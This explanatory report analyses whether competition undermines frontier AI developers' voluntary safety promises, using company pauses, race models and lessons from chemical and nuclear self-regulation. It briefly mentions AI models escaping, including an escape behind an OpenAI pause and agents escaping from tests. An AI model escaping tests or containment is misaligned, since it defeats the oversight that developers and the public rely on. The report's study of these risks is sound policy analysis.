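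Both pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for a short time without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence of goodwill, because OpenAI had reasons to act beyond its own safety policy. By September the European Commission could fine the company for breaking the AI Act, and another escape would have embarrassed it publicly. Stopping to repair a serious fault after an accident is also different from stopping before anything has gone wrong.

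These cases show that companies can restrain themselves voluntarily despite competition. They cannot show that competition has no effect, because nobody knows how long the companies would have held back without rivals. Public cases may also make restraint look more common than it is, since a company has good reasons to announce a pause but few to reveal that it considered one and carried on.

Better evidence would come from comparing how one company behaves when its rivals are close and when they are far behind. The restriction of Mythos Preview fits the theory that companies find restraint easier when they are ahead, but one case cannot confirm it.

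**Anthropic's release pause.** On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If rivals keep releasing new models, the pause will hurt Anthropic more every month, so this may be a harder test of voluntary restraint than earlier cases.

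In his essay, Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a company can counter it by example. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are his claims about his own company, but the pause lets outsiders check whether other developers follow.

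The pause is narrower than the 2023 pledge, which covered training as well as release. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic can apparently continue to train new models and use them internally, so it may lose sales without losing its technical lead. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time, but as of early December its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the pause, so Anthropic could end the pause without violating that policy.

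## Why would competition make a voluntary promise fail?

A voluntary promise fails under competition if each developer does better by breaking it, even though all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. Promises can still hold if others quickly notice a breach and punish it, or if developers think they would endanger themselves by racing. Among today's frontier developers, most of these conditions are only partly met.

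### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have promised to keep a costly safeguard, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons but also turns away some legitimate biologists. If both keep it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that developer takes customers from its rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 1. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, accidents put off some customers, and each earns 2. The table shows one developer's earnings, and the other faces the same choice.

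| | Rival keeps its safeguard | Rival drops its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguard | 3 | 1 |
| Developer drops its safeguard | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps its safeguard, the developer earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its safeguard, the developer earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the safeguard earns the developer 1 more in both cases, so both developers drop theirs and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep the promise still gains by breaking its own.

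A fine reverses the choice if the developer expects it to cost more than 1. With an expected fine of 1.2, dropping the safeguard when the rival keeps its own pays 2.8 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. When the rival drops its safeguard, dropping it too pays 0.8, which is less than the 1 from keeping it.

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 4 deters the developer if that chance is above 25%, but at a 10% chance, the fine must be above 10. Halving the chance of detection therefore weakens the rule as much as halving the fine.

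Suppose each point in the game is worth $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would be worth 0.01 points, far too little to change a company's choice even if the state caught every breach. The maximum EU fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be worth 15 points, enough to change its choice if it saw more than a 7% chance of paying the fine in full. That chance depends on whether a small AI Office can find and prove a breach.

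If a company breaks its promise, losing customers or staff can work like a fine that no regulator has to impose. But customers and staff also have to learn of the breach first.

### What changes if the game repeats

Developers compete over many models, so they can punish a broken promise later. Suppose each developer keeps its safeguard as long as the other does, but drops it permanently if the other breaks the promise. A developer that breaks the promise gains 1 in the current round, but then earns 2 instead of 3 in every later round.

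If the developer gives the next round a weight of *w* relative to the current one, the later losses are worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ and so on, which adds up to *w*/(1 − *w*). This total is at least 1 when *w* is at least one half, so the promise holds if the next round counts at least half as much as the current one.

The weight reflects both the developer's patience and the chance of another round. If a developer sees only a 40% chance that the race will continue after its next model, the later losses are worth at most 0.67, so it breaks the promise. The promise also fails from the start if both developers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both will drop their safeguards then. Because that will happen anyway, neither has anything to lose by breaking the promise one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

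Voluntary promises therefore work poorly when a race seems nearly over. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, similarly warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round than a repeated game.

Slow detection also weakens the threat of punishment. If the rival takes two rounds to notice and respond, the developer gains 1 in each of those rounds. The promise then holds only if *w* is at least 0.71.

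Retaliation is also a problem when the promise is about safety, because a developer must drop its own safeguard to punish its rival, which puts the public at greater risk. A developer that cares about safety may not want to do this, and its rival may know that. The threat to retaliate resembles the clauses that let OpenAI and, until February 2026, Anthropic lower their safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, though both companies justified the clauses on other grounds.

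People seem to respond to each other's recklessness in laboratory versions of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices and on whether they were behind. They took risks to catch up even when doing so hurt them. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and a company with lawyers and a board may behave differently from a participant in an experiment. But they suggest that one early breach can set off a cycle of retaliation.

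### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has a single round in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses its level of precaution on a scale from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

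The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes losing to another. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds a safe AI, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The race becomes more dangerous when there is more enmity between teams, and when cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a case in which skill differs between teams by up to twice the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

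| Probability of disaster | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they and their rivals are. If a team knows nothing about anyone's skill, cutting its precautions a little only slightly improves its chance of winning, but makes any win riskier. With two teams, this is enough to keep both fully cautious. But if the leading team knows that its rival is only 0.1 behind, at an enmity of 1 it will cut its precautions to 0.1, because otherwise the rival could overtake it by taking more risks. The chance of disaster is then 90%. A team with a comfortable lead is careful, but close races are dangerous enough to raise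 the average risk.

However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

The danger in the model comes from teams knowing who is ahead, not who is taking precautions, so the model does not show that monitoring safety promises is harmful. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what it learns by punishing a rival. The result is more relevant to public rankings of AI models, which let developers see how close their rivals are.

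### Gan's model of the current race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The paper follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If a lab slows down, its safety research has more time to make later models less dangerous, but the lab also spends more months with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger, so slowing down reduces the risk.

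Two forces make the labs go faster than they would like as a group. One is the contest for a commercial prize worth half of everything the labs have at stake. A lab that arrives one year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

The other force is the shared hazard. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, so a lab that speeds up imposes risk on the other two. A lab that cares only about its own payoff counts only one third of the extra risk it creates.

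Gan combines these forces into a "hurdle", the minimum reduction in cumulative risk a lab requires to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this, the shared hazard for 0.5, and ordinary impatience for 0.25. Under a common rule that slows all three labs equally, no lab loses its place and the group counts the whole risk, so the hurdle falls to the 0.25% from impatience.

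| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this model is the best one for the labs and ignores everyone else's losses. Under it, the labs would almost stop capability research. A rule that added only a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

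Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one lab adopts the rule's pace on its own, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve but would still be very valuable. Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 would probably do less in this model, because it restricts releases and not research.

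A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the common pace would fail, as in the two-developer game, because each lab would gain by speeding up again if the others kept to it. Adding competitors raises the probability of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four.

### Why audits might not slow the race

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would then put all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

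Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed. But the labs would speed up because the danger was lower, and the probability would rise back to 66%. Turning the Accord into law would not change this, because each lab could still choose its own speed.

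This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that an audit can change how much safety work a lab does, or how well it does that work, but cannot delay the lab. If an auditor found a serious fault and the lab stopped training until it had fixed it, the audit would act as a speed limit. The Accord could sometimes have this effect, since it calls for companies to fix the problems they find.

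In Gan's model, all three labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab shared its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use what they publish.

### How much depends on Gan's assumptions?

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that competition produces an 18-month takeoff, and it calculates how much slower the labs would go under a common rule. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

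A common rule makes less difference if AI is less dangerous. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule would reduce it to 3.8%, a difference of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest would also account for a smaller share of that difference. In the baseline, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed before the shared hazard, and 39% if it is removed after, for an average of 65%. At the lower level of danger, the average falls to 44%, so the shared hazard matters more than the contest.

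The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. At lower probabilities, impatience and the shared hazard alone would make the labs spend more than half of their computing power on capability research, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not directly comparable because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but they suggest that many researchers would reject the baseline.

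The model also fails to reproduce the race if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, though this does not mean that the labs would stop racing. With a takeoff that short and a contest as strong as in the baseline, they spend as much as they can on capability research.

The most important assumption may be that safety research makes progress if it has more time. If it made none, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. In the model, each lab also chooses one constant speed at the start and cannot respond to what its rivals do, which rules out promises backed by the threat of retaliation.

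### When developers can respond to each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia allow for such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies two firms that can change speed at any time. In their setup, safety knowledge advances steadily, and there is no danger as long as the most capable model stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, the firms risk a disaster that would end profits for both.

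Whether an agreement to develop AI no faster than safety work allows can last depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the agreement fails because each firm gains by racing whatever the other does. If the danger is high enough, even a selfish firm in the lead sometimes prefers to slow down, so permanent racing is not stable. At levels in between, firms may either race or keep the agreement, depending on what each expects the other to do.

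In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it raced too. Both firms would earn more if they slowed down together. A firm that refuses to slow down alone may therefore still keep a promise to slow down with its rival. The promise relies on the same threat as in the repeated game, that both firms will race forever once either breaks it.

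In this model, faster progress in safety research makes such promises easier to keep, because the firms can then develop quickly and still be safe. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes the labs race faster. The results differ partly because Gan's labs cannot make an agreement that depends on what others do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about whether a developer's own restraint reduces the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the most advanced model creates the risk, so the leader makes everyone safer by pausing. A developer that believes a rival will cause the same disaster anyway gives up the prize by pausing and gains no safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against treating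 the race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

Firms can hide models they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in part of the middle range of danger, a promise to slow down fails if a firm can race in secret long enough to build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. They suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR follow a developer's internal research. This would not help if the danger were low enough that a firm would gain from racing even when its rival could see it.

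### Can trust replace a penalty?

Trust becomes useful if a developer gets less from breaking the promise alone than from keeping it when its rival does too. Suppose dropping the safeguard alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the developer fears a catastrophe that would ruin it too. Each developer then prefers to keep its safeguard if the other does. But a developer that keeps its safeguard while its rival drops theirs still gets only 1, so it will keep the safeguard only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

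Some developers' leaders describe their situation this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for another model. The exchange is weak evidence of the developers' real incentives, since a developer that intended to break the promise would also want its rivals to believe in a pause.

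In this model, two firms can each stop for good, but each learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped, and fears that it may never stop. They race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and probably stop if it is high. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first and the problem disappears.

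Askell and colleagues list five changes that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to the numbers in the two-developer game:

- Developers trust each other more.
- Keeping the promise together becomes more rewarding (the 3 rises).
- A developer loses less if it keeps the promise alone (the 1 rises).
- A developer gains less by breaking the promise alone (the 4 falls).
- Breaking the promise together becomes more costly for everyone (the 2 falls).

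They also point out that being first is not always an advantage. A company that arrives later can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If second place in AI is nearly as profitable as first, developers have much less reason to neglect safety. But a close race makes cooperation harder, because a small breach may be enough to take the lead.

A developer can also try to change the incentives with a conditional pledge. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Both companies would then lose less by coming second. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was close enough and safe enough.

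### Promises that developers are free to make but not to break

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) shows that voluntary promises can work if breaking them brings a penalty. In the paper's simulation, teams copy the strategies of more successful teams. A careful team spends resources on precautions, while a reckless one might work 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, if recklessness has between about a 33% and 78% chance of ending in disaster, competition makes teams reckless even though they would all be better off being careful.

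Before competing, two teams can promise each other to be careful. If one breaks the promise, the other or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that refuses to promise faces no punishment, but the teams that wanted a promise will not be careful when they compete with it. Across much of the range of conditions, the most successful teams keep their promises and punish those who cheat. Punishment has to slow the cheater a lot and the punisher only a little. If it slows both equally, some teams continue to make promises and break them.

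This model fits frontier AI only in part. Like the 2019 model it builds on, from *To regulate or not*, it assumes that a disaster costs the reckless team its winnings and harms nobody else. This assumption lets Han and colleagues conclude that society should let teams take risks when disasters are unlikely, but the conclusion would not apply to a disaster that killed people outside the race. Developers also have few obvious ways to slow down a competitor that breaks its word, though Han and colleagues suggest damaging its reputation.

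Teams choose whether to make these promises, but are bound by them once they do. Among the existing rules, SB 53 comes closest to this arrangement, but a developer can escape its commitments by rewriting its safety framework. The European Commission could prevent that by making the commitments a developer offers binding, but only after opening proceedings.

### Which conditions hold today?

The table lists the main conditions for stable promises and how far they held among frontier developers in December 2026.

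| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Others can quickly see a breach | Partly: releases are public, but most training and internal use is not |
| A breach costs more than it gains | Mostly not: the Accord has no penalties and US state fines are small, while large EU fines are possible but untested |
| The promise is clear enough for others to recognise a breach | Sometimes: a deadline for a document is clear, but many safety promises are vague |
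| All serious rivals have made the promise | No: the Accord has only six signatories, all of them American |
| Developers expect the race to continue | Uncertain: they release models often, but some expect AI to speed up its own development sharply |
| Developers believe that racing endangers themselves | Partly: several leaders say so, but their estimates of the danger differ |

Belief in the danger has become more visible. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics objected that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. A developer also gives up very little by expressing public support unless that support changes what the company does.

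It would be easier to let rivals see what a developer is doing than to build trust between them. The Accord's auditors could learn about models that a company has not released, but Gan notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. California also keeps companies' summaries of the risks from internal model use confidential. Rivals therefore cannot rely on the audits or the summaries to check whether a developer has kept its promise. Rost adds that there is no forum in which developers must justify their safety decisions.

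Developers could try to agree on a common pace themselves, as far as antitrust law allows. They would need to define what counts as slowing down, give inspectors access to their training runs, and decide what happens to a company that cheats. They would also need to decide how to respond to rivals that refuse to join, including those in China. The Accord does none of this, so a developer that wants to slow down still has to guess what the others will do.

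## How have voluntary safety programmes fared in other industries?

Voluntary safety programmes in other industries have a mixed record. The US chemical industry's programme did not make its members cut pollution faster than other companies, though it may have prevented accidents. American nuclear operators run a much stricter programme that most observers call a success, but it has the backing of a regulator that can shut down their plants.

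### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the following years showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for their competitors' accidents. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.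 One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it limits how far competitors can punish each other.

King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 chemical plants, using data from 1987 to 1996. US law made these plants report their toxic releases, so the researchers did not have to rely on information from the programme itself. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

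Companies with unusually dirty plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In one calculation, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began, but by only about 2 points among members. Non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew the attention of activists and regulators to them. Members also got cleaner, since the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the programme does not seem to be the reason.

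### What if different kinds of companies join?

Members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to the programme, so comparing them can be misleading. The comparison can hide a 
programme's benefits if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce, or make a useless programme look effective if its members would have cleaned up anyway.

To address this, King and Lenox compared each plant with itself before and after its owner joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but few plants changed status, so this was a weak test. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

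*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join the programme without directly affecting the plant being studied. For example, if Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. The method would fail if cleaner technology at one plant made it much cheaper to clean up the others, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used statistical tests to check for this.

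A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found no reduction in pollution from membership in a voluntary programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution per employee by 7–9%. The version published in 2013, which used a larger sample, found a 15.9% increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme helped. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion can destroy their own plant,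 while pollution mostly harms other people.

### Did outside certification help?

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002 and made certification by outside auditors mandatory from 2005. Researchers could then compare changes in members' results after 2005 with changes at other plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for emissions from 821 plants and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

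The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, not whether its emissions were low. Illinois's audits of frontier developers will have a similar focus. The programme also had less left to improve because regulation had come to cover more of its activities. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, US rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

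Audits of management systems can still be useful. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on outside auditors, and two careful studies found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. However, companies choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may be unusually motivated.

### The 33/50 programme

Governments also run voluntary programmes. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It did not punish companies that refused or fell short.

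Releases fell by more than the 33/50 programme's target, but they had already been falling before it began. A 1999 study credited the programme with significant reductions. Innes and Sam (2008) note that later researchers disputed this, arguing that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time. Economists still disagree about whether the programme worked, even though they have plant-by-plant data and thousands of non-participants for comparison.

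Some other countries give companies stronger reasons to take part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that under a Mexican programme, a company with a "clean" certificate can delay inspections and possible fines, and that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to encourage participation.

### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

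Every two years, about 20 inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reveals the grades at a private meeting of all the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, but INPO has not given one since the late 1980s.

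INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has that authority, and it does its own inspections and can fine a utility or close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how the two work together. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, but the owner did not fix them. INPO kept pressing, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut. When the owner proposed a plan to reopen, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

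Utilities also have money at stake. Their mutual insurance company charges less for plants with good grades and would probably consider dropping a utility that left INPO. Federal law makes all operators share the cost if an accident at one plant causes very large damage. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact". The utilities also feared that another accident would turn the public against every plant.

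US nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s. Automatic emergency shutdowns are far less frequent, and the oil spill commission reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates. But every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Stricter NRC rules and growing experience may have contributed as much as INPO did. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, although the Peach Bottom case shows that INPO could change how a badly run utility operated.

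INPO also keeps its reports secret. Its officials told GAO that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. GAO found that the NRC had withheld about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

A successful programme can also give the government a reason to do less. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If utilities listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well as the NRC. INPO is also struggling to attract newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though several others said they might.

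### When voluntary schemes replaced rules

INPO supplements government regulation, but the oil spill commission also describes schemes that replaced it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Offshore drilling allows a rough comparison between voluntary practices and binding rules. For years the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, favoured voluntary practices and resisted a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety management system. US regulators announced such a rule only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. By then, Britain had required something similar for almost two decades. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than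 four times higher in US waters than in European waters.

Many of the same companies worked in both places, so the gap is unlikely to be due entirely to careful companies choosing to work in Europe. But drilling conditions and workforces also differ, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the gap came from the rules.

### What separates success from failure?

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three problems that self-regulation must overcome. Careless companies may join to improve their image, members may do less than they promised, and some companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The table shows what each programme could do about them.

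| | Outside checks | Pressure on poor performers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | None required | Mostly embarrassment in front of other members | No faster fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Auditors certify management systems | Loss of certification or membership | No detectable effect from certification |
| 33/50 | Public data on toxic releases | Bad publicity | Disputed |
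| INPO | Inspections by INPO and the NRC | Grades, insurance costs and the threat of closure | Large improvement, but no comparison group |

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, drew similar lessons in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He argues that effective programmes have impartial checks, either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and a way to change their rules.

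Outside checks seem to matter most when they assess results and bad results have consequences. Expulsion is an effective penalty only if membership is valuable. A chemical company could leave its trade association and keep operating, but a nuclear utility without INPO membership might lose its insurance.

Programmes also need to reach the worst performers. The American Chemistry Council, as the chemical association is now called, has cited government data in which fewer than 4% of facilities accounted for almost half of the industry's incidents. It used the figure to argue for enforcing existing rules better instead of adding new ones. The figure also suggests that a programme could improve most of its members and still leave much of the danger.

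Companies that share a reputation have a reason to start a safety programme, but not necessarily to make it work. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by improving the public's view of them without fixing the underlying problem.

These conclusions rest on only a few programmes. INPO has almost all the favourable conditions, so its history cannot show which are essential.

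### How far does this apply to AI?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies matter, so each could watch the others closely. But AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurer, and in the United States they have no regulator comparable to the NRC. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but includes no penalties, so it looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO. The European Commission could provide some of the missing pressure if it proves willing to use its power to restrict or recall models.

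AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO's inspectors visit fixed sites with a small number of reactor designs, so inspecting every two years is enough. AI inspections that far apart would miss several generations of models. ExxonMobil's chief executive described a milder version of this problem to the oil spill commission, saying that his industry kept moving to new places and new technologies.

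Nuclear utilities also gain little from outcompeting each other. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between them, which made it easier to share what they learned. AI developers are competing for a very large prize, and a developer that shares a detailed safety lesson might reveal how its model works. They could still share some findings, such as a new way that agents escape from tests, but they have more reason than nuclear operators to hold back.

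Measurement may be the hardest difference to overcome. The law made every large plant report its toxic releases, so researchers could show that Responsible Care was not cutting pollution. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and catastrophes might be so rare that years without one would prove little. A voluntary AI programme could therefore fail for a long time before anyone outside the companies could tell.

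## Does the loss of developer goodwill strengthen the case for regulation?

The loss of developer goodwill strengthens the case for regulation, but mainly for rules that developers cannot rewrite themselves. Goodwill here means a developer's willingness to take costly safety measures and help regulators beyond what the law requires. A law that only holds developers to their own promises also depends on goodwill, so it offers little protection once goodwill is gone.

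### The argument in three steps

1. Weak laws were tolerable while developers did more than the law required.
2. Competition erodes this extra effort.
3. The law must therefore require what developers no longer do by choice.

Some developers did more than the law required. No US law required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, or OpenAI to give a federal body access to its models. But by the end of 2024 companies could document only about half of what they had promised the White House, and DeepSeek had promised nothing. Weak laws were never adequate for developers that make no commitments or cannot show that they kept them, so the case for regulating these developers does not depend on a loss of goodwill. Rost, who compared six ways of governing AI, including the AI Act, considers voluntary commitments the weakest design, although they are the main mechanism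 in operation for the most capable systems.

The evidence is mixed on whether competition erodes developers' extra safety effort. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened promises at least partly because of rivals, but both also held back models or training in 2026. Gallagher writes that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". That conclusion comes from a project that looks for violations, so its cases probably overstate how often promises fail.

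New voluntary measures have also appeared, so goodwill has become harder to predict rather than simply smaller. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.

Customers sometimes reward restraint. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. But customers can see a public refusal much more easily than a badly designed biological test, so they will not reward every kind of safety work.

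Suppose five developers each have a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. If four would hold it back anyway, a law against releasing it changes the conduct of one, but if goodwill falls and only one would hold it back, the law changes the conduct of four. The law then matters more, but it is also harder to enforce, because the regulator has to watch four reluctant companies instead of one. A loss of goodwill therefore strengthens the case for inspectors and penalties as well as for new duties.

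### How dangerous do experts think the race is?

Many experts regard competition as one of the main dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons.
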